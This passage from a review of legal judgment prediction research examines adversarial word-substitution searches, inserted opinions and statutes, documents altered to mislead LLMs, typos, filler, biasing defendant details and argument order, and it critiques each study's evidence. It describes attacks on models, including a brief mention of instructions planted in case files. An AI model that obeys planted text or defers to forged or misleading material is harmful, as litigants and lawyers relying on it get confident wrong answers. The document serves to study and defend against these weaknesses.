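| Remove the dot after it | 0.17% | not reported | not reported |

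A later version of *Knowledge is Power* says that irrelevant changes made Legal-BERT alter "at least 14.40%" of its judgments, but none of the eight tests produces that figure. The version for the 2024 AAAI conference, *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, replaces it with "at most 11.27%", which matches one of the results. However, that result comes from sorting contract clauses into 100 categories, not from predicting court decisions. The edits aren't always irrelevant, either. The researchers point out that hiding the word "vegetables" in a clause about agriculture can make the clause hard even for a person to classify. On the court's findings about human rights, Legal-BERT never changed more than 0.34% of its predictions.

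Longformer, a network designed for long documents, was far more sensitive. BigBird, another such network, is harder to assess because its flip rate for hiding any one word is 16.65% in the earlier version of the paper and 3.9% in the conference version. The 3.9% matches BigBird's result for function words, so someone may have copied the wrong row.

Legal-BERT's 0.34% is compatible with the collapse that Raj and Devi found. The human rights test set has only 1,000 cases, so the 0.34% is probably a share of edited texts, with many for each case. That would mean a 500-word text has, on average, 1.7 words whose removal flips the prediction. Those words might all be in a few borderline cases, or most cases might have one or two. A random edit would rarely hit such a word, but a search is designed to find one and can also combine several substitutions.

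Chen, Zhang and colleagues also argue that Legal-BERT bases its predictions on words without legal meaning. They ranked the words and punctuation marks in each case by how much hiding them lowered the score of the correct answer, and kept only the top 5%. Legal-BERT still achieved 92% of its original F1 score. Full stops, commas and words like "the" and "of" were the most frequent items kept.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ranking used the correct answer to choose the words, which gave the shortened texts an advantage that no new case would have. Punctuation and function words are the most frequent items in any English text, so they would top the list even if the 5% were a random sample. The researchers observe that the words in the top 5% follow the same frequency pattern as the training data. A better measure would compare the share of all occurrences of "the" that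 make the top 5% with the share for "detention".

### Edits that use legal knowledge

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Kalt*, argue that search methods designed for general text work less well in law because they ignore legal knowledge. They trained a Chinese version of BERT on cases from the CAIL2018 collection to choose among 11 charges, and it was right on 90.4% of 1,100 test cases. They then extracted typical keywords for each charge and used them in two ways.

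One strategy weakens the features of the correct charge. In a homicide case, the program replaces "knife" and "death" with rarer words like "blade" and "perish". Phrases that homicide cases share with assault cases, such as "slightly injured", then count for more, and the classifier predicts intentional injury. The other strategy strengthens the features of a similar charge, for example by replacing a word for stealing with a word for robbing.

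They added these strategies to nine ways of altering Chinese text. Eight came from earlier studies, and the ninth, their own, combines seven of those eight. These are some of the accuracy scores that remained when the program could change up to 15% of the text, so a lower number means a more effective search:

| Way of altering words | General method | With legal knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the characters in a word | 88.8% | 83.2% |
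| Split a character into its components | 80.9% | 75.7% |
| Use a thesaurus | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| Use the nearest word vectors | 35.2% | 38.9% |
| Combine seven methods | 15.8% | 17.8% |

Legal knowledge helped the weakest methods and slightly hindered the strongest. Even without it, the combined general method reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 50.1% when edits were limited to 1% of the text. Zhang and colleagues did not test non-legal texts, so their experiment cannot show that general methods work worse in law than elsewhere. Their claim about the type of mistake has better support. When splitting characters caused a theft case to be misclassified, the wrong answer was robbery in 67% of cases if the method did not use legal knowledge and 96% if it did.

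We would expect that pattern if the program's edits had introduced robbery into the case. Replacing "knife" with "blade" is immaterial, but replacing "stole" with "robbed" is not obviously so, because robbery requires force or a threat and theft does not. If someone rewrote Reed's case to say that he robbed his neighbour of a drill, a classifier that predicted robbery would be responding to a legally relevant word. Zhang and colleagues reply that people can still recover the original meaning from the rest of the text. Perhaps they can, but a careful lawyer would notice the contradiction and ask what happened.

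The automatic checks don't help here. Word vectors put "steal" and "rob" close together because they appear in similar sentences. Zhang and colleagues also required the words in each pair to be the same part of speech and to differ by one character, then made what they call a simple manual selection. They do not mention lawyers. Comparing whole texts is even less informative. On one standard measure, the similarity between original and edited texts varied by only 0.014 across all the methods and amounts of editing, because changing a few words in a long document hardly affects the score. A threshold like Raj and Devi's 0.5 would presumably accept almost any edit.

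This problem affects just part of the experiment, since the robbery strategy applied only to charges of theft, robbery and forcible seizure. But the accuracy scores with legal knowledge count as errors both real failures and some answers that a lawyer might defend.

### Training on edited cases

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers run the search on their own classifier, add the edited cases to its training data with their original labels, and retrain it. Raj and Devi trained each classifier normally for three passes through the data, then for seven more with newly generated edits in each pass. As the table of H-BERT's scores shows, this restored 72% of the accuracy lost on the human rights cases and a little over half on the other two collections. It lowered accuracy on the original Indian cases by about three points, but did not lower it on the original cases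 in the other collections.

These gains were measured on edits from the same program that supplied the training examples. Raj and Devi did not test the retrained classifiers on typos, reordered sentences or irrelevant paragraphs, but another of their experiments gives some idea of what would happen. They translated the training cases into French and back into English, which changes the wording without targeting the classifier's weaknesses, and trained on those versions as well. H-BERT gained 2 to 7 points against the synonym search, compared with 18 to 30 from adversarial training. Training on one kind of rewording seems to help only a little with another, though part of the gap may arise because the search picks harder examples.

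Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training can fail even against the kinds of edits used in training. They retrained their classifier on cases edited with word vectors and legal knowledge, then ran the same search for edits on new cases. Accuracy under the search fell from 38.9% to 30.8%, and accuracy on unedited cases fell from 90.4% to 84.8%. Retraining on cases with split characters worked better, raising accuracy against those edits from 75.7% to 80.0%.

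They blame noise in the edited texts and the strength of the search. The training method may also have mattered, since they describe adding one batch of edited texts, while Raj and Devi generated new ones as the classifier changed. The labels may also have been wrong. If a program changes "stole" to "robbed" and keeps the label "theft", training on that example teaches the classifier to ignore a legally decisive difference, which can make it very stable but worse at drawing legal distinctions.

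### Steering attention towards causes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried to change what the classifier looks at. BERT processes a text in layers, and in each layer it updates its representation of every word by mixing in information from the other words. Attention weights determine how much each word contributes. Their method, causality-aware attention, adjusts those weights in the following steps:

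1. One tool identifies expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "she" and "the first applicant".
2. Another breaks sentences into a subject, a predicate and an object: "the first applicant", "had received", "supplement".
3. The program joins these pieces into a graph, merges nodes with the same meaning and drops near-duplicates.
4. It converts the graph into a table $A$, with a 1 for each pair of words that it treats as jointly affecting the judgment and a 0 for every other pair.
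5. In each layer, it adjusts the attention scores $S$ before the network turns them into weights:

$$S'=\alpha S+(1-\alpha)\,S\odot A$$

6. The last layer uses the result to predict which articles the state violated.

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Pairs marked 1 keep their scores, while the program multiplies the scores of pairs marked 0 by $\alpha$. The supposedly irrelevant words still get some weight, because attention weights are proportional to $e^{S'}$, which is positive even when the score is zero. Shrinking a negative score towards zero actually increases the pair's weight. With $\alpha=0.5$, a score of −2 becomes −1, and the pair counts for about 2.7 times as much as before, relative to a pair whose score did not change.

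A more basic problem is that the extraction tools analyse grammar without using any legal knowledge. They could extract a subject, a predicate and an object from "Reed is white" as easily as from "Reed took the drill". The method's "causal information" is closer to the main content of the sentences, which includes many facts that the law ignores.

The measured benefits are small. On the human rights cases, macro-F1 rose from 66.0 to 68.5, and the flip rate for hiding any one word fell from 0.34% to 0.25%. On contract clauses, it fell from 11.27% to 10.35%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used their eight kinds of edit to decide which version of the model to keep during training, so these improvements don't show whether the model handles unfamiliar edits better.

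Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, replace the grammar tools with a method closer to legal analysis. They cite Chen, Zhang and colleagues as proof that changes to punctuation can significantly alter predictions, although hiding a punctuation mark changed only 0.18% of Legal-BERT's predictions on human rights. Their method first extracts keywords from case descriptions. An LLM with access to a legal dictionary then keeps those that relate to the elements of an offence, and the program groups words with similar meanings, such as "steal" and "pilfer", into a single factor.

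A statistical algorithm then looks for causal links among the factors and charges. Often the data show that two factors are connected but not which one influences the other, so the program gives the LLM relevant legal texts and asks it to choose a direction. Because the LLM may be wrong, the program samples several possible graphs and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. It estimates each factor's effect on a charge by comparing otherwise similar cases with and without that factor. Finally, it trains ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, with a penalty for attention that departs from those estimates:

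$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}+\lambda\sum_{i}(a_i-g_i)^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions. In the second, $a_i$ is the attention on word $i$, $g_i$ is the estimated strength of its factor, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The LLM helps build the graph, but ALBERT makes the prediction.

The filter discards dates and the names of people and places. This removes one way a defendant's origin could influence the result, but dates can be legally relevant, for instance when the defendant's age at the time of the offence matters.

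On Chinese charges that are easy to confuse, such as fraud and extortion, the method was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 88.5% for ordinary BERT. The causality-aware attention of Chen, Zhang and colleagues reached only 86.2%, so its advantage on human rights cases did not carry over to these charges. The LLM's choice of links does seem to help, because accuracy fell in all five groups of charges when Liang and colleagues replaced those links with the same number of random ones.

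They also report that their method is robust, but they tested the causal estimates, not the predictions. Adding a random variable to the graph or using only part of the data barely changed the estimated effects, and replacing a real factor with noise reduced its effect to almost zero. These are sensible checks on the graph, but none of them involved editing a case description, so ALBERT might still change its prediction if "flat" were replaced with "apartment".

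## How do typos, irrelevant text and advocacy affect language models?

A search program can reverse a BERT classifier's prediction by swapping a few ordinary words. Randomly swapping such words hardly affects LLMs, which are easier to mislead with text about the law, such as a statute that does not apply, someone's opinion about the verdict or a persuasive argument for one side.

### Rule, facts and conclusion

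Lawyers often set out a decision as a syllogism, an argument that applies a general rule to particular facts to reach a conclusion. For the stolen drill, it runs as follows:

- Rule: anyone who dishonestly takes another person's property, intending to keep it for good, is guilty of theft.
- Facts: Reed dishonestly took his neighbour's drill, intending to keep it for good.
- Conclusion: Reed is guilty of theft.

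A predictor can apply the wrong rule, misunderstand the facts or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. In *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to cause each kind of mistake. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, three open models small enough to run on one graphics card (Baichuan2, ChatGLM3 and a Chinese version of Llama 3) and Farui, a legal LLM from Alibaba. Chen and colleagues later grouped their own immaterial edits similarly.

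Each question gave the facts of a Chinese criminal case and four possible charges. One charge was right, and law graduate students had marked the other three as easy to confuse with it. The researchers edited the text in ways they thought should not change the answer. They disturbed the rule by adding the statute for a wrong charge, with a note that the model could refer to it, or by naming a wrong charge in the question. They disturbed the facts by replacing words with synonyms, describing the weather or adding the elements of a wrong charge (the conditions that make up that crime). They disturbed the conclusion by writing that someone thought the defendant had committed a different crime, or that the defendant had committed that crime in the past.

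They measured the relative drop in accuracy:

$$\text{drop}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after the edit}}{\text{accuracy before the edit}}$$

These are the drops in accuracy on 3,323 cases, in percent. A negative number means accuracy rose. Hu and colleagues say the results were similar on another 15,806 cases, from the CAIL2018 collection.

| Part disturbed | Edit | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM3 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 | Farui |
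|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (accuracy before editing) | 77.7 | 73.4 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 84.9 |
| Rule | Add the statute for a wrong charge | 6.3 | 11.2 | 6.9 | 30.6 | 2.9 |
| Rule | Name a wrong charge in the question | 16.0 | 27.0 | 22.7 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Facts | Swap an ordinary word for a synonym | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| Facts | Swap a legal element for a legal synonym | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
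| Facts | Add a wrong charge's elements, taken from its statute | 31.3 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 36.7 | 12.1 |
| Facts | Add "It's a dark night, a perfect time for murder" | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Conclusion | Mention a previous crime | 7.6 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 36.4 | 5.1 |
| Conclusion | Add a pupil's opinion | 8.5 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 37.7 | 12.5 |
| Conclusion | Add a judge's opinion | 19.3 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 44.2 | 34.6 |

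Replacing words with ordinary synonyms had almost no effect on accuracy. But Hu and colleagues chose the words at random, so this doesn't show that the models would stay accurate if someone chose the words most likely to cause errors. The abstract of *J&H* lists typos among the errors it covers, but the paper's results include no separate test of them.

Adding the judge's opinion to the prompt lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 67.9% to 37.9%, so at least 30 of every 100 answers changed, and probably more, since some wrong answers may have become right. The paper's list of edits swaps the wording for "judge" and "lawyer", so this result may be for a lawyer's opinion. The drops for the other opinion were 21–43%. Opinions lowered accuracy most at the beginning or end of the prompt and least in the middle.

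### When is it a mistake to agree with a judge?

A judge's opinion of a case is excellent evidence of what a court will decide. The inserted opinions were always wrong, but the models had no way to detect that. All five models lost more accuracy after a judge's opinion than after a pupil's, which is reasonable if they are forecasting decisions but a fault if they are supposed to apply the law to the facts. A pupil's opinion should not matter for either purpose, so the fall in Farui's accuracy from 84.9% to 74.3% after one was inserted is stronger evidence of a problem.

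Hu and colleagues added the elements of a wrong charge to the end of the case facts. This edit is harder to defend as immaterial because, like changing "stole" to "robbed", it can introduce what looks like a new fact. Legal experts prepared the edits in *J&H*, but the large drops in that row may include some answers that a lawyer would accept.

*OpenExempt* (2026), a benchmark about which possessions people can keep in a US bankruptcy, shows how to avoid this problem. A program calculates the right answer from facts and statutes stored in coded form. The benchmark's designers could therefore add a debtor's 28-day trip to Arizona for a boating course, knowing that it did not change which state's law applied.

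### Three attempts to make the models steadier

Hu and colleagues then tried adding the statute that best fitted the facts, telling the model to reason step by step through the elements of the crime, and giving it two typical cases as examples. They retested four of the models on the added elements. These are the drops in accuracy when the elements came from a statute, in percent:

| Model | No help | Best-fitting statute | Step-by-step reasoning | Two example cases |
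|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 31.3 | 15.8 | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| ChatGLM3 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 | 36.7 | 12.6 | 33.7 | 33.1 |
| Farui | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 27.3 |

Supplying the statute helped all four models, though Farui only slightly. But someone has to find the right statute first, and a retrieval tool that returns the wrong one introduces the same error as the researchers' edit. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference, perhaps because small models from 2023 and 2024 were not good at it.

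Hu and colleagues conclude that examples do not improve robustness, but their figures are more mixed. The examples almost eliminated Baichuan2's drop but more than doubled Farui's. One example involved the right charge and the other a similar charge, so the pair was also a hint that the answer was one of those two.

### Newer models and the wrong law

Current models are much better at Chinese criminal law than earlier ones. In *ChJGBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 each scored about 0.97 out of 1 for naming the charge in unedited criminal cases. Advocacy should be less likely to change a model's answer when the model is nearly certain of the charge, but scores on unedited cases don't measure this.

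*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of such resistance when models were given misleading legal texts. Its 1,127 multiple-choice questions were about how one EU law affects another, for example by repealing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% with the relevant documents. The researchers then used another model to change dates, exceptions or the relationship between provisions in the documents so that they pointed to a wrong answer. Gemini's accuracy fell to 14.0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, even though the prompt allowed it to disregard text that seemed misleading.

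A lawyer given a forged copy of a regulation would probably make similar mistakes until they looked up the original. The models could check the forgery only against their own memory, which was often wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models rely on the documents they receive than that they reason badly about them. This reliance is as bad as poor reasoning for someone using a legal research tool, because a wrong or outdated document can lead to a confident wrong answer.

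Molfetta and colleagues also argue that larger models are more easily misled. With the altered documents, Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), answered 31.8% of questions correctly, while GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, answered 13.4% correctly. But these models come from different companies, so they differ in more than size. Within a family, size made little difference. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS scored 13.7%, and the larger of two Qwen models did slightly better than the smaller one. Molfetta and colleagues also suggest that models are more vulnerable in law than in medicine, but four of the seven models did worse with misleading medical texts than with misleading legal ones.

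### Irrelevant details about the defendant

Unlike a statute or a judge's opinion, a defendant's looks have nothing to do with the charge. In *JUDICIOUS* (2025), Dai and Lin tested whether such personal details change the charge that an LLM predicts. For each of 11 charges, including theft, fraud and rape, they took five real Chinese cases and used LLMs to generate 45 similar ones, making 550 cases in all. They then made 13 versions of each case by adding information about the defendant's age, wealth, appearance, gender or sexual orientation. With the unmodified cases, this made 7,700 texts. They kept the ages between 18 and 75 because Chinese criminal law may treat younger and older defendants more leniently, so an age outside that range could be legally relevant.

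The tests covered three general models (ChatGLM3, ChatGLM4 and a Chinese version of Llama 2) and three legal ones (DISC-LawLLM, Lawyer-LLaMA and HanFei), all with 6 to 13 billion parameters. The added details changed the share of charges named correctly by at most four percentage points, with one exception: Lawyer-LLaMA's share fell by 57 points when the text described the defendant as pretty.

Dai and Lin do not explain that collapse. Their "sensitivity bias score" offers a clue:

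$$\text{SBS}=\frac{N_{\text{light}}+N_{\text{other}}-N_{\text{serious}}}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{light}}$ and $N_{\text{serious}}$ count the answers that named a less serious and a more serious charge than the correct one, respectively. $N_{\text{other}}$ includes answers with no charge or a nonexistent charge, so a model that stops answering properly looks lenient. Lawyer-LLaMA scored 0.96 on the "pretty" cases, close to the maximum of 1. This score may reflect leniency towards attractive defendants, failure to name a usable charge, or both.

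Most of the other models had slightly negative scores, which Dai and Lin interpret as harsher treatment of defendants with these personal details. However, they report no scores for the 550 cases without the details, so the models might tend to choose charges that are too serious with or without them.

Dai and Lin also used Cohen's kappa to measure how consistent the answers were. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. HanFei scored between 0.81 and 0.95, but the Chinese Llama 2 scored between 0.16 and 0.27, even though its accuracy had hardly changed. Dai and Lin did not rerun identical texts, so some of the answers may have changed only because the models vary between runs.

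The experiment covers only charges, because most of the models were too poor at predicting statutes and prison terms. The charge depends largely on what the defendant did, while a judge has more discretion over the sentence, so personal details might well affect sentences more.

### Typos and filler from people without lawyers

About three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026). The paper cites a survey in which US federal court clerks and chief judges complained that these litigants' documents were hard to read, left out important information and made the main facts hard to find in a confusing story.

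To imitate some of these problems, Lou and Shin edited 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams. The questions test legal reasoning. One, for example, asks about the conditions for a simple agency contract under Swiss law. The results therefore do not measure how often an edit would change a predicted court outcome.

They gave the questions to three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, with a typo in every fourth, third or second word. Accuracy generally fell for all three models, although more typos did not always lower it further. GPT-4.1 nano began several answers by saying that something was probably a typo. Text with this many typos looks much worse than most people's writing. In one example, the model has to select the statements that "do nt apply", and a slightly different typo could have removed the negation and changed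 the question.

Lou and Shin also added sentences about beautiful scenery. In one version, they put 10 or 30 of them before the question and the same number after it. In another, they put two between each sentence of the question and the next, and two between each answer choice and the next. Accuracy again tended to fall, and the ranking of the models changed. They draw no firm conclusion about the size of any of these effects, and the sample of 100 questions is too small for one. Each accuracy score has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so modest drops and changes in ranking could be due to chance.

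Typos seem to affect larger models less, at least outside law. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), typos in 20% of characters changed 16% of the answers of a model with 0.8 billion parameters, but only 6% for one with 9 billion. They changed at most 3% of the smaller model's answers about medical triage, because enough of the clues remained readable. Most statements of facts probably repeat enough information to limit the effect of typos in the same way, except when a typo changes a date or a sum of money that appears only once.

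The content of filler seems to matter more than its length. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested models on everyday disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Irrelevant neutral text changed the probability that GPT-4.1 would find the writer blameless by an average of 2.6 percentage points, while irrelevant negative text changed it by 11.9 points. In *J&H*, the sentence about murder also did more harm than one about fine weather. A tenant's angry story about the landlord may therefore affect a model more than Lou and Shin's scenery did.

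Missing facts may be a bigger problem than typos or filler, but the experiment did not test them. Lou and Shin cite a study in which LLMs filled in missing information with unstated assumptions 41.1% of the time. If Reed forgets to mention that he left a note promising to return the drill, a model can still predict the wrong verdict even if it corrects every typo and ignores all the filler.

Someone can also plant instructions for the model in a document, so a legal tool should treat everything in a case file as material to assess and never as commands.

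### Why a judge should be open to persuasion

Unlike typos and irrelevant text, arguments are supposed to affect the decision. A hearing would be pointless if nothing the parties argued could change the judge's mind. Courts follow the principle *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". Suttle and Lillis justify it by saying that each party has a right to make their case and that a judge who has heard both sides is more likely to decide correctly.

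A judge should nevertheless respond to the content of an argument, not its polish. Suppose the judge in Reed's case has overlooked the question of intention. If Reed's lawyer raises it, and the evidence shows that Reed meant to return the drill, the judge should acquit him. Hearing the same point from a more eloquent lawyer would give the judge no further reason to acquit. A judge who responded to eloquence would favour people who can afford better lawyers. In practice, content and polish are hard to separate, because a clear explanation can help a judge understand a point that a muddled one would obscure.

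### Fifteen cases that divided the judges

To measure persuadability, Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the US, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four LLMs acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive and GPT-4o the least, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in between. LLMs also acted as judges, in 20 set-ups that often differed only in how much reasoning the same model did. In each of about 24,000 trials, the judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, then named the winner.

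The researchers assigned the advocates to the sides at random. If only the merits of the case mattered, each advocate would win about half the time. For two advocates who win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ trials against each other, persuadability is

$$p=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, then $p=(75-25)/200=0.25$. Adding 0.5 to $p$ gives that advocate's win rate, 75%. The overall score combines all six pairings of the four advocates.

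The next table converts the scores into success rates and adds two follow-up experiments. In one, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they recorded the judge's decision without any arguments, then asked the judge again with only an argument for the losing side.

| Judge | More successful advocate wins, all pairings | Wins in the most unequal pairing | Winner changes when the order is reversed | Decision changes after a one-sided argument |
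|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69% | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 82% | 22% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 85% | 27% | 82% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

*The last two columns are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro. Except for GPT-5 nano, the figures are for the set-up with more reasoning.

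Every judge favoured some advocates over others. Across all 20 set-ups, the more successful advocate won 58–70% of the time, and in the most unequal pairings the figure ranged from 63% to over 90%.

GPT-5 nano has the lowest figure in the first column of percentages, apparently because its decisions were almost random. Reversing the order changed them 58% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar score for a better reason, since it clearly favored one party in 13 of the 15 cases. The party it favored had actually won in about half of them, as one might expect from a judge with its own views on difficult questions.

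One-sided arguments swayed the largest proprietary models much less than the others. Their advantage was smaller when they were given arguments from both sides, and the more persuasive advocate still succeeded 60% of the time, so many decisions depended on who wrote the arguments. More reasoning usually made these models slightly less persuadable, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

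The models' resistance also depended on how the argument was presented. The last column gives the results for arguments presented in a fresh prompt. When Suttle and Lillis instead sent the argument as a reply to the judge's own decision, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 55% of trials rather than 11%, while GPT-5.1 did so in 11% rather than 17%. A lawyer who argues with a chatbot's first answer may therefore get a very different result from one who includes the same argument at the start.

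### How much does the order of arguments matter?

Reversing the order of the two sides' arguments changed the winner in 11–58% of trials, although the order should not affect a court's decision. Some models consistently favoured one position. Both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, favoured the party they read about second, while DeepSeek's reasoning model favoured the first. Most of the large proprietary models had no clear preference, but reversing the order still changed some of their decisions.

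Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of arguments affects decisions beyond the ordinary variation between runs, but for some judges this is less certain than they suggest. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in 92% of runs. This implies that two runs on the same case would disagree 8–15% of the time, depending on how the unusual answers were spread over the cases. Its decisions changed 11% of the time when the order was reversed, which is within that range, so the order may have had no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which implies that two runs would disagree only 3–6% of the time, far less than the 18% of decisions that changed when the order was reversed. Even this comparison is imperfect, because good arguments for both sides could make a judge less consistent. Rerunning the same arguments in the same order would settle the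 question.

The order of the possible answers can matter too. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 14 open models and GPT-4 whether insurance policies covered 138 kinds of loss. They varied the question in nine ways, for example by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or by listing the options in the opposite order. Small changes like these could lead to very different conclusions. The study concerned how ordinary people would understand a policy's wording, which is only one step in deciding an insurance case.

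### Legal content or rhetorical form?

Suttle and Lillis looked for two signs that the LLM judges were responding to legal content. First, they let the advocates see a summary of the arguments from the real case. If GPT-4o usually lost because it had missed important points, the summary should have helped it catch up. Second, they compared US and Irish cases. LLMs probably know more about US law than Irish law, so if legal knowledge makes an argument persuasive, the choice of advocate should matter more in US cases.

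The summaries helped, but not much. In one experiment, the same model argued both sides, but only one side had the summary. That side won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges, but its success rate was only 51–68%, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant. Access to the best arguments therefore explains only a small part of why some advocates did better. Some of the rest may come from explaining legal points more logically, rather than from empty rhetoric.

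In 34 of 40 comparisons, the choice of advocate also mattered more in US cases than in Irish ones. This fits the idea that legal content matters, but there were only five cases from each country, and the US cases might have left more room for argument.

Simpler features of the text had some influence. With Gemini 3 Pro, the advocate who made fewer points won about 55–57% of the time, while with the Qwen models the one who made more points won more often. Arguments that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied on its purpose, though advocates may turn to the law's purpose when the wording is against them.

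### Do lawyers find the same arguments persuasive?

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the argument they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the LLM judges did. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the LLM judges consistently did. One graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro last by a clear margin.

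The LLM judges may have responded to something that lawyers do not value, or two graduates may be too few to show what lawyers value. Suttle and Lillis did not test experienced judges on the same cases. Good advocates presumably influence human judges too, so it is unclear whether the more persuasive advocate's 60% success rate before Claude Sonnet 4.5 is worse than what litigants already face. Suttle and Lillis regard the acceptable level of influence as a political question, because it depends on how much disadvantage a justice system should tolerate for people who argue their cases badly.

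## Do predictors rely on text that gives away the result?

Most predictors learn from facts that a court wrote down after hearing both sides, and often after deciding who should win. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain why these facts differ from what the parties had beforehand. Each side revises its story in reply to the other's, and witnesses change their evidence at the hearing. The court then decides which version to believe and keeps only the facts that bear on the rules it applies. If the judgment includes a finding that Daniel Reed intended to keep the drill, the classifier's input already contains the answer to the hardest question in the case.

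Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from the previous ten years that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 used information available before the judgment, and only seven of those used text. The 12 papers reported scores between 56% and 79%, while some of the others reported 98% or 99%.

A giveaway can state the result explicitly, as in "the claim for unfair dismissal was struck out", or only suggest it. A judge who writes that the claimant "failed to establish" an allegation has not yet announced a decision, but would be unlikely to write this about a claim that succeeded. Researchers can also create clues by accident when they assemble a collection of cases. If most losing cases come from one type of document and most winning cases from another, the page layout will predict the result. Deleting the sentences that announce the decision removes only the explicit giveaways.

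### Two hundred phrases from the Employment Tribunal

Watson and colleagues measured how much classifiers of British employment cases depend on text that gives away the result. They took the facts from the earlier *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), in which an LLM had condensed judges' summaries of what the parties said. The LLM's summaries averaged about 80 words, and its instructions were designed to keep the outcome out of them.

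DeepSeek then read the judgments, described each claim in a few words and labelled 32,030 training claims as wins, losses or "other". A legal expert with access to the full judgments labelled another 1,128 claims for testing. Settled claims count as losses even if the claimant received money, whereas Semo and colleagues counted settlements as wins.

Two law PhD students who specialized in employment law read the test summaries, predicted the outcomes and marked any text that revealed the outcome. At least one of them marked such text in 289 claims (25.6%), so the instructions to the LLM had not worked very well.

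All but one of the trained classifiers did better on the marked claims than on the others. The exception used only single words, which seldom reveal who won. The words "unfairly" and "dismissed" could appear in any unfair dismissal case, but the phrase "was unfairly dismissed" is more likely to be the tribunal's finding.

The marked claims might also have been easier for some other reason, so Watson and colleagues removed the giveaways and looked at what happened. Their best classifier gave weights to 5,000 three-word phrases. They had DeepSeek check each phrase, without seeing its weight, and it flagged 200 that could reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". Many of these had unusually large weights. The researchers then tested the classifier with and without them:

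| Phrases available to the classifier | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 in training, but the 200 masked in the test | 60.85 |
| The other 4,800, after retraining | 61.62 |
| Legal experts reading the same summaries | about 51 |

A program that always answered "loss" would score about 22, so the 200 phrases carry a lot of information. But masking them in the test lowered the score by only 1.42 points, and retraining without them lowered it by only 0.65. If these were points of accuracy, the drops would equal about 16 and 7 of the 1,128 claims. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments can still be used as training data if researchers check them for text that reveals the result.

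The strength of this evidence depends on the list of phrases, which is not very reliable. A law professor and a law PhD candidate each classified a sample of 30 phrases, and they agreed on 73%. DeepSeek's classifications matched the candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%. It had flagged 20 of the 30, so if the professor flagged 15, we would expect 50% agreement by chance.

Some of the flagged phrases probably don't reveal the result. One of the paper's examples, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the ordinary legal name for a claim about unpaid wages, so a worker could write it on the claim form before any decision. If wage claims succeed more often than other claims, a classifier can legitimately use the phrase, and part of the 56.07 comes from such information.

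The list may also have missed real giveaways. If so, the small losses from masking understate the problem. A classifier that can no longer use "claimant failed to" may still use another phrase from the same sentence. Masking also cannot restore facts that the judge left out. The retrained classifier was still given summaries of finished judgments, so its score of 61.62 does not measure how well it would do with claim forms.

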